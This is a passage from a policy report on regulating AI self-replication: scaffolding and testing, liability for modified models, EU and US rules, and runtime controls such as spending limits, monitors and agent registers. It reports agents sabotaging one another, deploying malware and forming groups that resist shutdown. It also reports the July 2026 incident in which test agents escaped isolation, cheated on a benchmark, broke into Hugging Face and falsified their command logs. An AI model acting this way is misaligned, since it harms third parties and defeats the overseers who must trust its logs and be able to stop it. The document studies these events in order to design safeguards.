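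Liu and Han ran the most careful comparison, with seven models in three scaffolds. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, which most earlier studies had not done. Changing the scaffold typically altered the outcome of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, and so did running the same agent again. Some published gains from better scaffolding are therefore probably noise. Where Liu and Han had enough tasks to set a bound, the difference between two scaffolds was at most 2 to 5 points. Dan and colleagues similarly found that, for open-weight models, the choice of scaffold affected cost more than accuracy.

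These results mostly concern fault repair, which developers have worked on intensively for years and at which the best models have little room left to improve. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in Dan and colleagues' revised test, so no scaffold could have added more than 0.6 points. Hu and colleagues saw the opposite pattern on open-ended work such as writing a whole program, where only the strongest models consistently benefited from the more complex scaffold. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a study by Starace in which the scaffold changed scores by up to 28 points on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. At the harder level, the most capable model gained the most, contrary to Starace's prediction that better models would depend less on the scaffold.

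None of these studies tested replication, but it is a long task with varied steps, so it probably resembles the open-ended work more closely. Guan and colleagues' worm, however, depended heavily on purpose-built tools.

Another, simpler problem with the reply is that Liu and Han compared three finished products, all of which could already run commands. They did not compare an agent that had the key to a cloud account with one that didn't. Better models may make clever prompting unnecessary, but they will still need access to a second machine before they can copy anything to it.

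### Combining approved models

A downstream developer can combine separately approved models into one system. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed why testing models one at a time is inadequate. They divided harmful tasks between a capable model with good safeguards and a weaker model with poor ones. The capable model did only the difficult but harmless parts, yet together the models completed the tasks much more often than either could alone.

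Self-replication might not require any model to misbehave. The shop could use three agents from different developers: one forecasts demand and orders capacity, another rents the machines, and the third installs everything on the shop's software list, which includes the weights and scaffolding of all three agents. If the forecasting agent orders more capacity than the owner authorised, the result is an unauthorised working copy of the whole system. None of the agents has copied itself, and each received only a routine request, so training them to refuse to self-replicate would not have prevented this. A ban that refers to an AI system copying "itself" would apply only if the law treated the three agents as a single system.

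Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups. For example, each agent might stop when a person tells it to, but also have the job of restarting any other agent that has stopped. The group would then be hard to shut down even though every agent obeyed. Developers rarely look for this. Apart from some basic tests for Claude Opus 5, Anderson knows of only one multi-agent test in the reports that developers publish with new models.

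Agents working as a group do not necessarily achieve more for the same effort, however. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents shared a forum while they searched 15 software projects for security flaws. They found 266, while agents working independently found 21. But the group used about four times as many tokens and searched more of the code. Where both searched the same code, the two methods were about equally efficient. They found only 12 flaws in common, so the main benefit of cooperation seems to have been a wider search.

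### Three agents with conflicting tasks

In another experiment in the same August 2026 publication, Anthropic gave agents instructions that could not all be carried out. Each run used three instances of the same Claude model in Claude Code, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine held a program. Anthropic told each agent to rewrite it in a different language and did not mention the others. There were 120 four-hour runs for each model.

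All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage those agents. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Anthropic describes some of what the agents deployed as "self-replicating malware".

The older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, usually either fought until one agent had locked the others out or never settled the conflict. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, though sometimes only after one agent had won by force and then reversed its actions. In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene. Anthropic cautions that more capable models are not necessarily better at this, and that they can take forceful action faster.

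In the replication tests by Palisade and by Zhou and Freeman, people told the agents to spread. Here, the agents turned to sabotage and malware without being asked, because other agents kept undoing their work. An examiner who gave the same job to a single agent would never have seen this. The set-up gave the agents the powers they used. In one run, an instance of Mythos Preview noted that its full administrator rights let it revoke the others' access, but that this might harm real colleagues.

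Anthropic's examples from the experiment are scripts and disguised programs, not copies of a model's weights, so the experiment does not show a model replicating itself. A ban on breaking into computers may not apply either, because the agents had legitimate access to the machine they competed over. To forbid this behaviour, a regulator would also need a rule about sabotage or malicious code.

The experiment also does not show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired it, but does not say how common or serious that behaviour was. The researchers made a conflict almost certain and gave the agents the means to act against each other, and no person stepped in for four hours. Two departments of a company could easily give their agents incompatible instructions, but those agents might have fewer permissions, and somebody might notice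 the conflict. Anthropic also expects real-world agents to behave less alike than three instances of one model.

### What a test with one scaffold can establish

A replication test with one scaffold may underestimate the model's capability, because a better scaffold may raise the success rate. The difference can be large. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same model and scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one. An examiner who saw only the lower score could easily have attributed it to the model's limitations.

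The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do, partly because it does not always build special scaffolding or give them as much computing power as they could use. A single test of propensity, however, sets neither a lower nor an upper limit on how likely a model is to attempt a forbidden act, because a different scaffold could raise or lower that likelihood.

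Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", requiring protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. It is hard to know how large the buffer should be, because the gaps in the table above range from 2 to 23 points and there is no particular reason to expect the gap for replication to fall within that range.

The authority would probably learn more from examining why runs failed than from applying a fixed margin. In Liu and Han's experiment, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. The lower scores were associated with answers that reached a length limit, which OpenCode did not let the model continue. A programmer could fix that in an afternoon, and the authority might find an equally small obstacle in the stage-by-stage record of a replication test.

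The authority could not require a new test for every change to the scaffolding. Research that Liu and Han cite found that popular scaffolds are updated more than twice a day, and that 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold did not significantly improve its score. A better rule would require a new test when an agent gains a new kind of tool, credentials for more machines, or the ability to start other agents. The shop could then install routine updates freely, but would need a new test before giving its agent the key to the cloud account.

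## Who is responsible after a model has been changed

If the online shop needs a new test before its agent gets the key to the cloud account, lawmakers have to decide who must run that test and who is responsible for the result. The candidates include the developer of the base model, a firm that fine-tuned it, the contractor that wrote the scaffolding, and the shop itself. Of these, only the developer of the base model has dealt with the authority that approved it.

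### Three ways to assign the duty

Williams and colleagues set out three options. Governments could regulate downstream developers directly, require original developers to limit risky changes, or pass no new rules and rely on liability law and voluntary guidance. They could also combine these.

Under the first option, a firm that fine-tuned a model might have to register with the authority, test the result for new dangerous capabilities, and report incidents. The authority could then act directly against a firm that caused a problem, instead of going through the original developer. Even if firms only had to register, the authority would learn who is changing models and how.

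The main drawback of regulating downstream developers is the number of firms involved. Microsoft's service for using and customising OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 organisations to more than 18,000 in 2023. Compliance is a bigger burden for a start-up than for a large company, so some small firms might close and others might ignore the rules. Downstream developers may also be unable to find the risks they are supposed to report. For example, the shop that accidentally taught its agent to start machines without asking could not have reported behaviour it didn't know about.

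The second option places the duty on the original developer. The developer could check who its customers are before letting them fine-tune a model, restrict the kinds of fine-tuning it allows, and leave a safety margin in its tests for improvements others will make. Many large developers say they already do some of this. The authority would have far fewer companies to supervise.

Most of these measures, however, are impractical for open-weight models. The authority would also have no power over a downstream firm that made a dangerous change, and a developer could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning it is forbidden to do itself. Strict duties might lead developers to prohibit modifications or to store customers' conversations for long periods. Few developers would release an open-weight model if they had to answer for everything anyone later did with it. A duty to test the most dangerous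 version they can make before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, is more reasonable because developers can fulfil it while they still control the weights.

The third option relies partly on tort law, which lets people claim compensation when somebody's carelessness harms them. Tort law can deal with dangers that no legislator foresaw, and it costs careful companies little. But it develops slowly, and claimants have to prove that a developer's carelessness caused the harm, even though the developer has most of the evidence. Voluntary guidance is quicker to produce, and courts might use it to judge whether a developer took reasonable care, but nobody would have to follow it.

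Tort law is a poor match for a behavioural red line, which forbids an act whether or not it does damage. The owner of a machine that hosts one harmless copy would have little reason to sue. If copies of the shop's agent later do enormous damage, the shop may be worth far less than the claims against it. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model becomes its "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, and can therefore be liable for defects. That would give honest companies a good reason to test their changes, but no reason to worry about harmless copies.

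Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance first. They say governments that regulate original developers should also require those developers to assess how others might modify their models. Governments should then monitor whether modified models cause harm before imposing duties on those who modify them. In 2025, Williams and colleagues described verifiable examples of such harm as "surprisingly scarce".

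This is sensible for most risks, because early failures will usually be small enough to learn from. It is riskier for self-replication, where the first serious failure might leave copies running that nobody can find. Requiring firms to register if they give modified models control of servers would be cheap enough to introduce without waiting.

### How other regulators treat modified products

Anyone who wants to modify a certified aircraft in the United States or the EU needs a *supplemental type certificate*. For example, a company that adds winglets (upturned wing tips that save fuel) to an existing airliner has to test how they affect the whole aircraft, as well as whether they are well made. Regulators treat minor changes more lightly, and may require an entirely new certificate for a fundamental redesign.

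A generic drug maker has to show that its product is equivalent to the original, with the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength. The original manufacturer needs prior approval for major changes to its drug, but only has to notify the regulator of minor ones. Williams and colleagues suggest that AI regulators could sort modifications in a similar way.

The aircraft comparison works well for scaffolding, because the authority would want to know how a new tool affects the whole agent. The drug comparison is less apt, because a generic manufacturer wants its product to match the original, while people fine-tune a model to make it different. They could reasonably demonstrate equivalence only for the forbidden behaviour, by showing that the modified model attempts unauthorised copying no more often than the base model did.

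Such a demonstration need not be large, at least for a fixed set of scenarios. If a model attempts to copy itself in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no attempts in 300 independent runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Seeing none would therefore be fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. It would be weak evidence about the model's behaviour in scenarios the developer left out, and 1% is still too high for an agent that does thousands of jobs a day.

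Both comparisons also assume that the regulator can find the people who modify the product. Few companies can refit an airliner, and they can't easily hide the work, but a hobbyist can fine-tune a small model at home.

### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places most duties for general-purpose models on the *provider*, normally the company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

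A company that crosses this line has to document its modification and comply with rules on the data it used. If the Act treats the original model as posing systemic risk, the company must also notify the European Commission and assess and reduce such risks. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* states that it is not legally binding, but that the Commission will follow it when enforcing the Act. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include fines, took effect on 2 August 2026.

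Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near the line. Take a model with 100 billion parameters that its developer trained on 50 trillion tokens. Engineers estimate training compute at about six operations per parameter per token, so the original training took

6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is above 10²⁵, the level at which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A third of it is 10²⁵, so a downstream developer becomes a provider if its modification uses more than that. (The two thresholds are the same only because of the numbers in this example.)

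Now suppose a firm fine-tunes all the weights on 50 million tokens, roughly the text of 400 books. That takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10⁷ = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations,

which is more than 300,000 times too little. The firm would need almost 17 trillion tokens to cross the line. Even the hostile fine-tuning in the study by O'Brien and colleagues, which used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training, would have fallen short by a factor of about 600.

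Many developers don't publish their training compute. If a downstream developer can't find or estimate the figure for a model with systemic risk, the Commission uses a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, instead. The compute used by the firm in the example would still be less than a hundred-thousandth of that.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". It chose a relative threshold because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model, and it did not want to discourage people from modifying small ones. It also expects that a change using a third of the original compute would alter the risk in ways the original provider could not have foreseen. That may be right, but changes using much less compute can also alter the risk in unforeseeable ways.

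When customers fine-tune a hosted model through the provider's own service, it is not always clear who has modified it. The Commission would decide case by case, and who controls the weights may be an important factor. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, a model fine-tuned by its original provider counts as the same model however much compute the fine-tuning uses. The provider still has to manage the model's risks throughout its life. But if a licensing authority used this definition, its approval could cover versions it had never tested.

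Scaffolding uses no training compute, so it cannot trigger the rule. A company that builds an agent around someone else's model is the provider of an AI *system*, and Hacker and Holweg point out that the Act's main duties for general-purpose models do not apply to system providers.

California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, counts compute differently. As enacted in 2025, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the original training and any later fine-tuning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. This prevents a company from avoiding the law by dividing its training into stages. However, adding 3 × 10¹⁹ operations barely changes a model's total. The wording also leaves room to dispute whether a firm that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model has "trained" a frontier model itself.

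### What should trigger a new approval

The compute used to change a model is a reasonable guide to whether somebody has built a substantially more capable one, but it doesn't reliably show whether the model will still refuse to copy itself, because developers can train refusals away with very little compute.

Training compute is also hard to define. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether the total should include failed training runs, or the compute used to generate synthetic training data. They also say that many models now perform better when given more time to work on an answer, which doesn't increase their training compute. A company that knew the threshold could also stop training just below it.

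Williams and colleagues compare several other triggers, including company size, the type of data and the gain in capability. The table shows whether each of five changes the online shop might make to its agent would set off the triggers most relevant to self-replication. The permissions column follows the rule suggested earlier, that new tools or credentials require a new test.

| Change | A third of training compute | Safeguards knowingly altered | Gain in capability | New permissions | New use |
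|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains out the model's refusals | No | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
| Weakens refusals by accident while fine-tuning | No | No | Perhaps | No | No |
| Installs better scaffolding with the same tools | No | No | Yes, if a test shows it | No | No |
| Gives the agent the key to the cloud account | No | No | Depends on the earlier test | Yes | Perhaps |
| Moves the agent from answering customers to running servers | No | No | No | Probably | Yes |

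Of these triggers, capability is the closest to the actual danger, but the shop would have to test the agent's capability just to learn whether testing was required. A trigger based on use is simpler, but an agent's job may reveal little about its access. A customer service agent carelessly given an administrator's password can do more harm than a server agent with tight limits.

A change in permissions is a useful trigger for a new test because somebody at the shop normally has to grant them, so the shop knows about the change in advance. But this trigger would miss an agent that acquires credentials nobody meant to give it, as well as both kinds of weakened refusal in the table. A sensible rule for the shop would therefore require a new test before the agent gains the ability to start machines or reach its own weights, and again after any fine-tuning while it has that ability. The duty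 would fall on the company that grants the access, because it knows what the agent can reach, even though it may know little about how the model works.

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third rule and add "consequence scanning", a structured check for harm that a modification might cause. If the scan found a major risk, the company that modified the model would become a provider, however little compute it had used. Fine-tuning a model on well-chosen industrial data would usually raise no concern, but fine-tuning it on hate speech would. They apply the same test to changes that involve no training. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would not normally make the company a provider, but connecting it to the documents of a nuclear oversight agency probably would.

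Hacker and Holweg's test would cover a firm that deliberately trained out a model's refusal to copy itself, but it might not cover a firm that gave the model the key to a cloud account. They think tort law and the Act's rules for high-risk systems should deal with most faults in the software around a model, and they would treat the software's builder as a model provider only if the consequences could be catastrophic. It is debatable whether giving one more agent a cloud account could have catastrophic consequences.

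Williams and colleagues outline a narrower test. A downstream developer would have duties only if the original model was regulated. The developer must also have knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards, or had other reason to believe the risk had become unacceptable. Such a reason could be a warning from the original developer, a large gain in the model's relevant skills, or heavy use of compute. They suggest the compute figure might start as high as 10% of the threshold for original models. With the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, that would be 10²⁴, over 30,000 times the compute used for the fine-tuning in the example.

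A developer that met the test would have to register and show that its change had not made the risk unacceptable, or that it had controlled the risk another way, such as by confining the model to a restricted environment. Williams and colleagues also suggest a possible exemption where the original developer has shown that the model would be safe even without its safeguards. This would reward companies for worst-case testing. For replication, though, a result with one set of tools might not hold with another, so the exemption should lapse when an agent gains new permissions.

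### Passing the ban on through usage licences

A developer can also forbid self-replication in its usage licence and require anyone who passes on a modified version to include the same clause. If everyone in the chain complies, the clause will bind the shop even though it has never dealt with the original developer. An authority could require such a clause before approving the model.

The EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from certain documentation duties, though not those with systemic risk. To qualify, a model's licence must generally allow use for any purpose. But the European Commission accepts specific safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, as long as the terms are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular users. It also accepts a requirement to pass the model on under the same or comparable terms. A narrowly worded ban on unauthorised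 self-replication would probably meet these conditions.

Enforcement is weak because the developer, not the authority, would have to discover the violation, identify the person responsible and decide whether a lawsuit was worth the cost, and suing customers is bad for business. Somebody could also upload a modified version without the clause, and later users might never learn that it existed. Developers may use their terms mainly to protect themselves, for example through an indemnity clause that makes the customer pay if somebody sues over a modified model.

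The clauses give customers notice, however. Williams and colleagues report that original developers' terms typically prohibit customers from circumventing safeguards. A company that has accepted such terms can hardly claim that it removed the safeguards innocently, which would matter under any law where responsibility depends on what the company knew.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of individual models, which would avoid most arguments about what counts as a new model. They suggest, for example, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They think five to ten firms in the United States work at the frontier of AI.

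They compare AI development to banking rather than to drug manufacturing. What a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory doesn't usually make that drug more dangerous, so it makes sense to approve drugs one at a time. Regulators supervise a bank as a whole because a failure in its procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. A widely used AI system likewise depends on continuous monitoring and on the security of the company that runs it.

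A covered company might have to report regularly on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in its models and systems, and on major decisions that could substantially increase risk. This duty would apply whether the company described its decision as releasing a new model, updating an old one or connecting an existing model to new software. It would work well for hosted models, which their providers change often. It would also cover agents that a company uses only internally, and the protection of its weights against theft.

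A company might try to avoid the rule by spreading its spending over several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one, and that this tactic would be obvious because so few firms work at the frontier.

The more serious objection is that the rule would miss the shop and most other people who modify open-weight models, because they will never spend $1 billion on AI research. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself across four countries in Palisade's test, runs on a single rented chip. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and say they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier. Strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would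 invest heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient.

Regulating companies therefore suits the part of the problem that a large provider controls. Russell's proposal to license companies and register systems would cover somewhat more, provided that modified systems had to be registered separately.

### American approval without a licensing law

In 2026 the United States had something close to a licensing system, though no law had created one. In an executive order of 2 June, the government set up a voluntary framework for the most advanced models and explicitly declined to authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. The immediate concern was hacking, not self-replication. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model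 Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that access returned on 1 July.

OpenAI cooperated more with the government on GPT-5.6. On 26 June it gave the model to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to limit the release. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The administration reportedly finalised its framework in early August but did not publish it.

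The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing, because companies have seen what can happen if they don't cooperate. The think tank criticizes the administration but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that officials can decide in secret which companies may release a model and who gets it first. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

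It is doubtful that the arrangement covers modified versions. The government decisions that the Center for American Progress describes concerned which models a company could release, when, and to whom. None set conditions for fine-tuning a model the government had already cleared or for building new scaffolding around it. The unpublished framework may contain such conditions, but downstream developers can't comply with them if they haven't seen them.

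The order against Anthropic was effective because the company controlled access to both models, so withdrawing them also cut off the agents that customers had built on them. The same order would do little about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. The framework covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so an older open-weight model with its refusals removed would probably fall outside it, even if it could replicate itself.

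### Constitutional limits on approval rules

An American law that required approval for models, or for changes to them, would probably be challenged on free speech grounds under the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025) consider approval rules sound policy, and in *Governing AI R&D* they examine how courts might respond to such a challenge.

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms used in training as speech, but not the weights. Their main precedent is a 1990s case brought by Daniel Bernstein, who needed a government licence to publish an encryption program he had written. The courts sided with him on source code, which programmers write and read, but an appeals court did not extend this to object code, which only instructs a machine. Mark and Scher think weights are more like object code, because people do not discuss ideas by exchanging trillions of numbers. The Bernstein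 decision does not bind other courts, so the question remains open.

Even if a court regarded releasing a model as speech, the government could still require approval if it set clear standards, decided promptly, allowed courts to review its decisions and had to justify any refusal. Clear standards would be hard to provide under a secret framework, and prompt decisions would be hard to make if each of the many thousands of modified models needed approval.

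What the test checks would also matter. Courts are strictest with rules that single out particular topics or opinions, which must be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling government interest. Rules that are neutral about content need only be substantially related to an important interest. Critics could argue that a language model only produces text, so any test of its behaviour restricts what it can say. This objection is weaker against a ban on self-replication than against a ban on, say, instructions for making weapons, because examiners would check whether a second copy was running on somebody's machine, whatever text the model had produced.

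The government would also need authority from Congress. Under the *major questions doctrine*, an agency cannot claim sweeping new powers from a vague or old law. Mark and Scher think a new statute is therefore necessary, and worry that the normal process for writing regulations would be too slow for AI. A statute could help by setting the ban itself and letting the agency update the tests.

Scaffolding may be harder to regulate than weights, because much of it is ordinary source code that people write, read and discuss. If Mark and Scher are right about Bernstein's case, a rule that required approval before publishing such code would be open to legal challenge. Requiring a test before a company gives an agent the credentials to start new machines would be much easier to defend, because programmers could still publish whatever they liked.

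## What can be stopped while a system is running

A law could require the online shop to test its agent before giving it the key to the cloud account, but the test won't stop an agent that starts to misbehave a month later. Somebody then has to notice what the agent is doing and have the power to stop it.

Who can stop a spreading agent depends on how it spreads. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) describes several ways agents could multiply. They could steal customers' access keys to a hosted model and run more agents at those customers' expense. They could break into computers and install an open-weight model there, or copy their own weights to an outside server. They could also recruit agents that are already running. A provider can quickly cancel a stolen key to its own model, but it has no way to stop an open-weight model running on someone else's computer.

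### Providers of hosted models

The provider of a hosted model can ask customers to identify themselves before giving them access, and ask for more evidence from those who want to fine-tune it. The provider can also screen the fine-tuning examples and repeat the replication test on the fine-tuned model before the customer can use it. This retest is probably the most useful step for a ban on self-replication, because it could also catch a model that has lost its safeguards by accident.

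While an agent is running, the provider can see much of what it does, because at each step the scaffolding resends a record of the model's commands and their results. An automated monitor can search this record for signs of copying. But the record may not show who owns the machines or what the operator has permitted, so the monitor may not be able to tell a legitimate move to a new server from a forbidden one. An agent could also divide its work between models from several providers, so that each provider would receive only part of the record.

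If the monitor finds something, the provider can refuse the request, suspend the account or withdraw the model from everyone. Suspending an account stops every agent that depends on it, wherever the scaffolding is running. If the agents are using a stolen key, the provider also has to cut off the customer who owns it, at least until that customer gets a new key.

### Operators of agents

The shop decides what its agent can reach, even though it cannot inspect a hosted model's weights. It can give the agent a credential that expires at night, works only for certain machines and gives no access to the files that contain the weights.

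A spending limit can also stop extra copies. Suppose a rented machine costs $2 an hour and the owner has permitted five. Five machines cost $240 a day, so the owner sets that as the daily limit. If the agent starts a sixth machine at the start of the day, the money runs out after 20 hours. The extra copy stops then, but a limit on the number of machines would have kept it from starting. Neither limit helps if the agent breaks into a computer and runs a copy there, because somebody else pays for that computer.

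Limits on network access can keep an agent from reaching strangers' computers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes software that the chip company NVIDIA launched in September. It confines each agent to an isolated environment and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave. Salesforce has connected part of this software to Slack, its workplace messaging service, where an employee can approve or reject an agent's requests for more permissions.

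Blycha and colleagues think such approvals may be adequate for low-risk work inside one company. For riskier work, they point out that the employee may have lacked the authority to approve the request, and that someone may later edit or delete the message that recorded it.

Copying also makes human approval harder, because every copy can send requests. An employee who can properly review 20 requests a day can supervise four agents that send five each. If each agent makes four copies, there will be 20 agents sending 100 requests a day. Blycha and colleagues would set a limit for the whole group and suspend further copying until the employee catches up. They would also prevent an agent from approving requests from its own copies.

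### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was both the provider and the operator in July 2026, when its agents left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a model-sharing website. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

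Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the required way, so they looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also entered a customer's application at Modal, another cloud company, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

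Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, through a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July started a separate investigation, which connected the two events the next day. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

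OpenAI could have acted much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff repaired the affected service, but the leaders of that response did not know about the message board, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

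OpenAI ran the test without some of the usual safeguards so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. When it later gave a model ChatGPT's normal instructions and scaffolding, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that its monitor for the models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Both results suggest that a provider's controls can be very effective when they are switched on. However, the second result is for the monitor as it was in August, after OpenAI had studied the incident, so it may overstate how well the monitor would handle a new kind of attack.

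An operator also cannot assume that an agent's log is accurate. Wijk and colleagues found falsified records of commands in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All the falsifications they found were small tests, but they could not rule out having missed better ones.

None of the published accounts describes an agent replicating itself by setting up a working copy on another machine. OpenAI launched the agents, and the group of attackers grew because agents recruited others that were already running. Hugging Face reported that the system for directing the attack moved itself between public services, but moving that system is not the same as copying a model and its scaffolding.

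A ban on replication would therefore not have applied. Russell's ban on breaking into computers would have applied, but his penalty of removal from the market would have little effect on a model that was never on sale. The Next Web notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model either. Rules that apply to a whole company, like those that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would fit this case better.

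Some experts objected to headlines about a "rogue" agent. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward as saying that the agent had done what it was asked to do, by cheating. Woodward was right that the attack grew out of the assigned task, but he spoke before the detailed reports came out. Wijk and colleagues later found that agents had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack accelerated, more than 90% quickly joined in anyway, though some refused. A behavioural red line would apply regardless of the agents' motive.

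OpenAI quarantined the internal model's weights and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

The news site CyberScoop reported that fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details, and that Alabama's issued a subpoena. On 16 November California sued the company, alleging it had endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the break-in as the most severe activity of this kind the company has identified from its models.

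### Model-sharing websites and cloud companies

A website that distributes weights can delete a model's files, require an account for downloads and block people from uploading the same files again. It can recognise a file by its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. But changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint, so this method catches only exact copies. The website cannot monitor what people do with a model after they download it.

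Deleting the files could still hinder an agent that downloads its weights, as some of Palisade's did, because it would have to find another source.

Cloud companies have more direct control because they own the machines. They can check a customer's identity and payment method, limit how many chips a new customer can rent, and switch off any machine. They can also see how busy a chip is and how much data moves in and out, but they don't normally read customers' files. An unauthorised copy of a model may therefore look much like a small company's chatbot, unless the hardware can provide a signed statement of which program it is running.

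A cloud company therefore often depends on someone reporting the problem or a customer noticing an unusually large bill. Criminals already use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and Crawley and Tanaka consider this a precedent for agents that steal computing power.

The copies may also be in several countries. The chain of copies in Palisade's experiment ran from Canada to India, and an authority would have needed help from whoever controlled each machine to stop it. If small models eventually spread through household devices, there might be no cloud company for an authority to ask for help.

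### Registering agents and their copies

Several proposals would create registers so that anyone who deals with an agent can find out who is responsible for it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) recommends a public register that ties the actions of AI agents to known humans, and predicts that this will eventually require international coordination. Blycha and colleagues describe Kevin Werbach's plan for three levels of registration. The highest level would include a bond, money set aside in case the agent causes harm. The EU already has a database for high-risk AI systems, but it probably leaves out most agents and does not control what a registered system does.

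The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, proposed by Blycha and colleagues in November 2026, would require the person responsible for an agent to register it before it starts work and sign a set of rules that software can apply. The rules would state whether the agent may copy itself and why, how many copies it may make, whether those copies may make more, where they may run, and when their permission expires. This would clarify most of what a ban on "unauthorised" copying leaves unclear.

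Suppose the shop's rules let the agent make up to five copies of itself but don't let those copies make more. When the agent tries to make a copy, a separate program checks the request against the rules. If they allow the copy, the program registers it under the original agent and gives it a credential with no more authority than the original's. The program denies any request for a sixth copy or from a copy to copy itself. If the shop later cancels the original agent's credential, the copies' credentials stop working too.

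An unregistered copy has no valid credential, so banks, cloud companies and other businesses in the scheme would refuse to deal with it. It would have trouble renting a server or selling its work, but it could keep running on a computer it had broken into, as long as it needed nothing from those businesses. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme cannot prevent an open-weight model from spreading to machines outside it, and that its benefits depend on the share of agents that people register.

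Many businesses also accept orders from anyone with a password and a working credit card. Unless they can tell an agent from a person, an unregistered agent could pose as an ordinary customer.

Registration would probably not have helped Hugging Face in July either. The company did not learn whose agents had attacked it until five days after it disclosed the attack, but an agent that breaks into a computer does not need to show its registration. The scheme is better suited to commercial agents like the shop's, which need accounts and payments to do their jobs.

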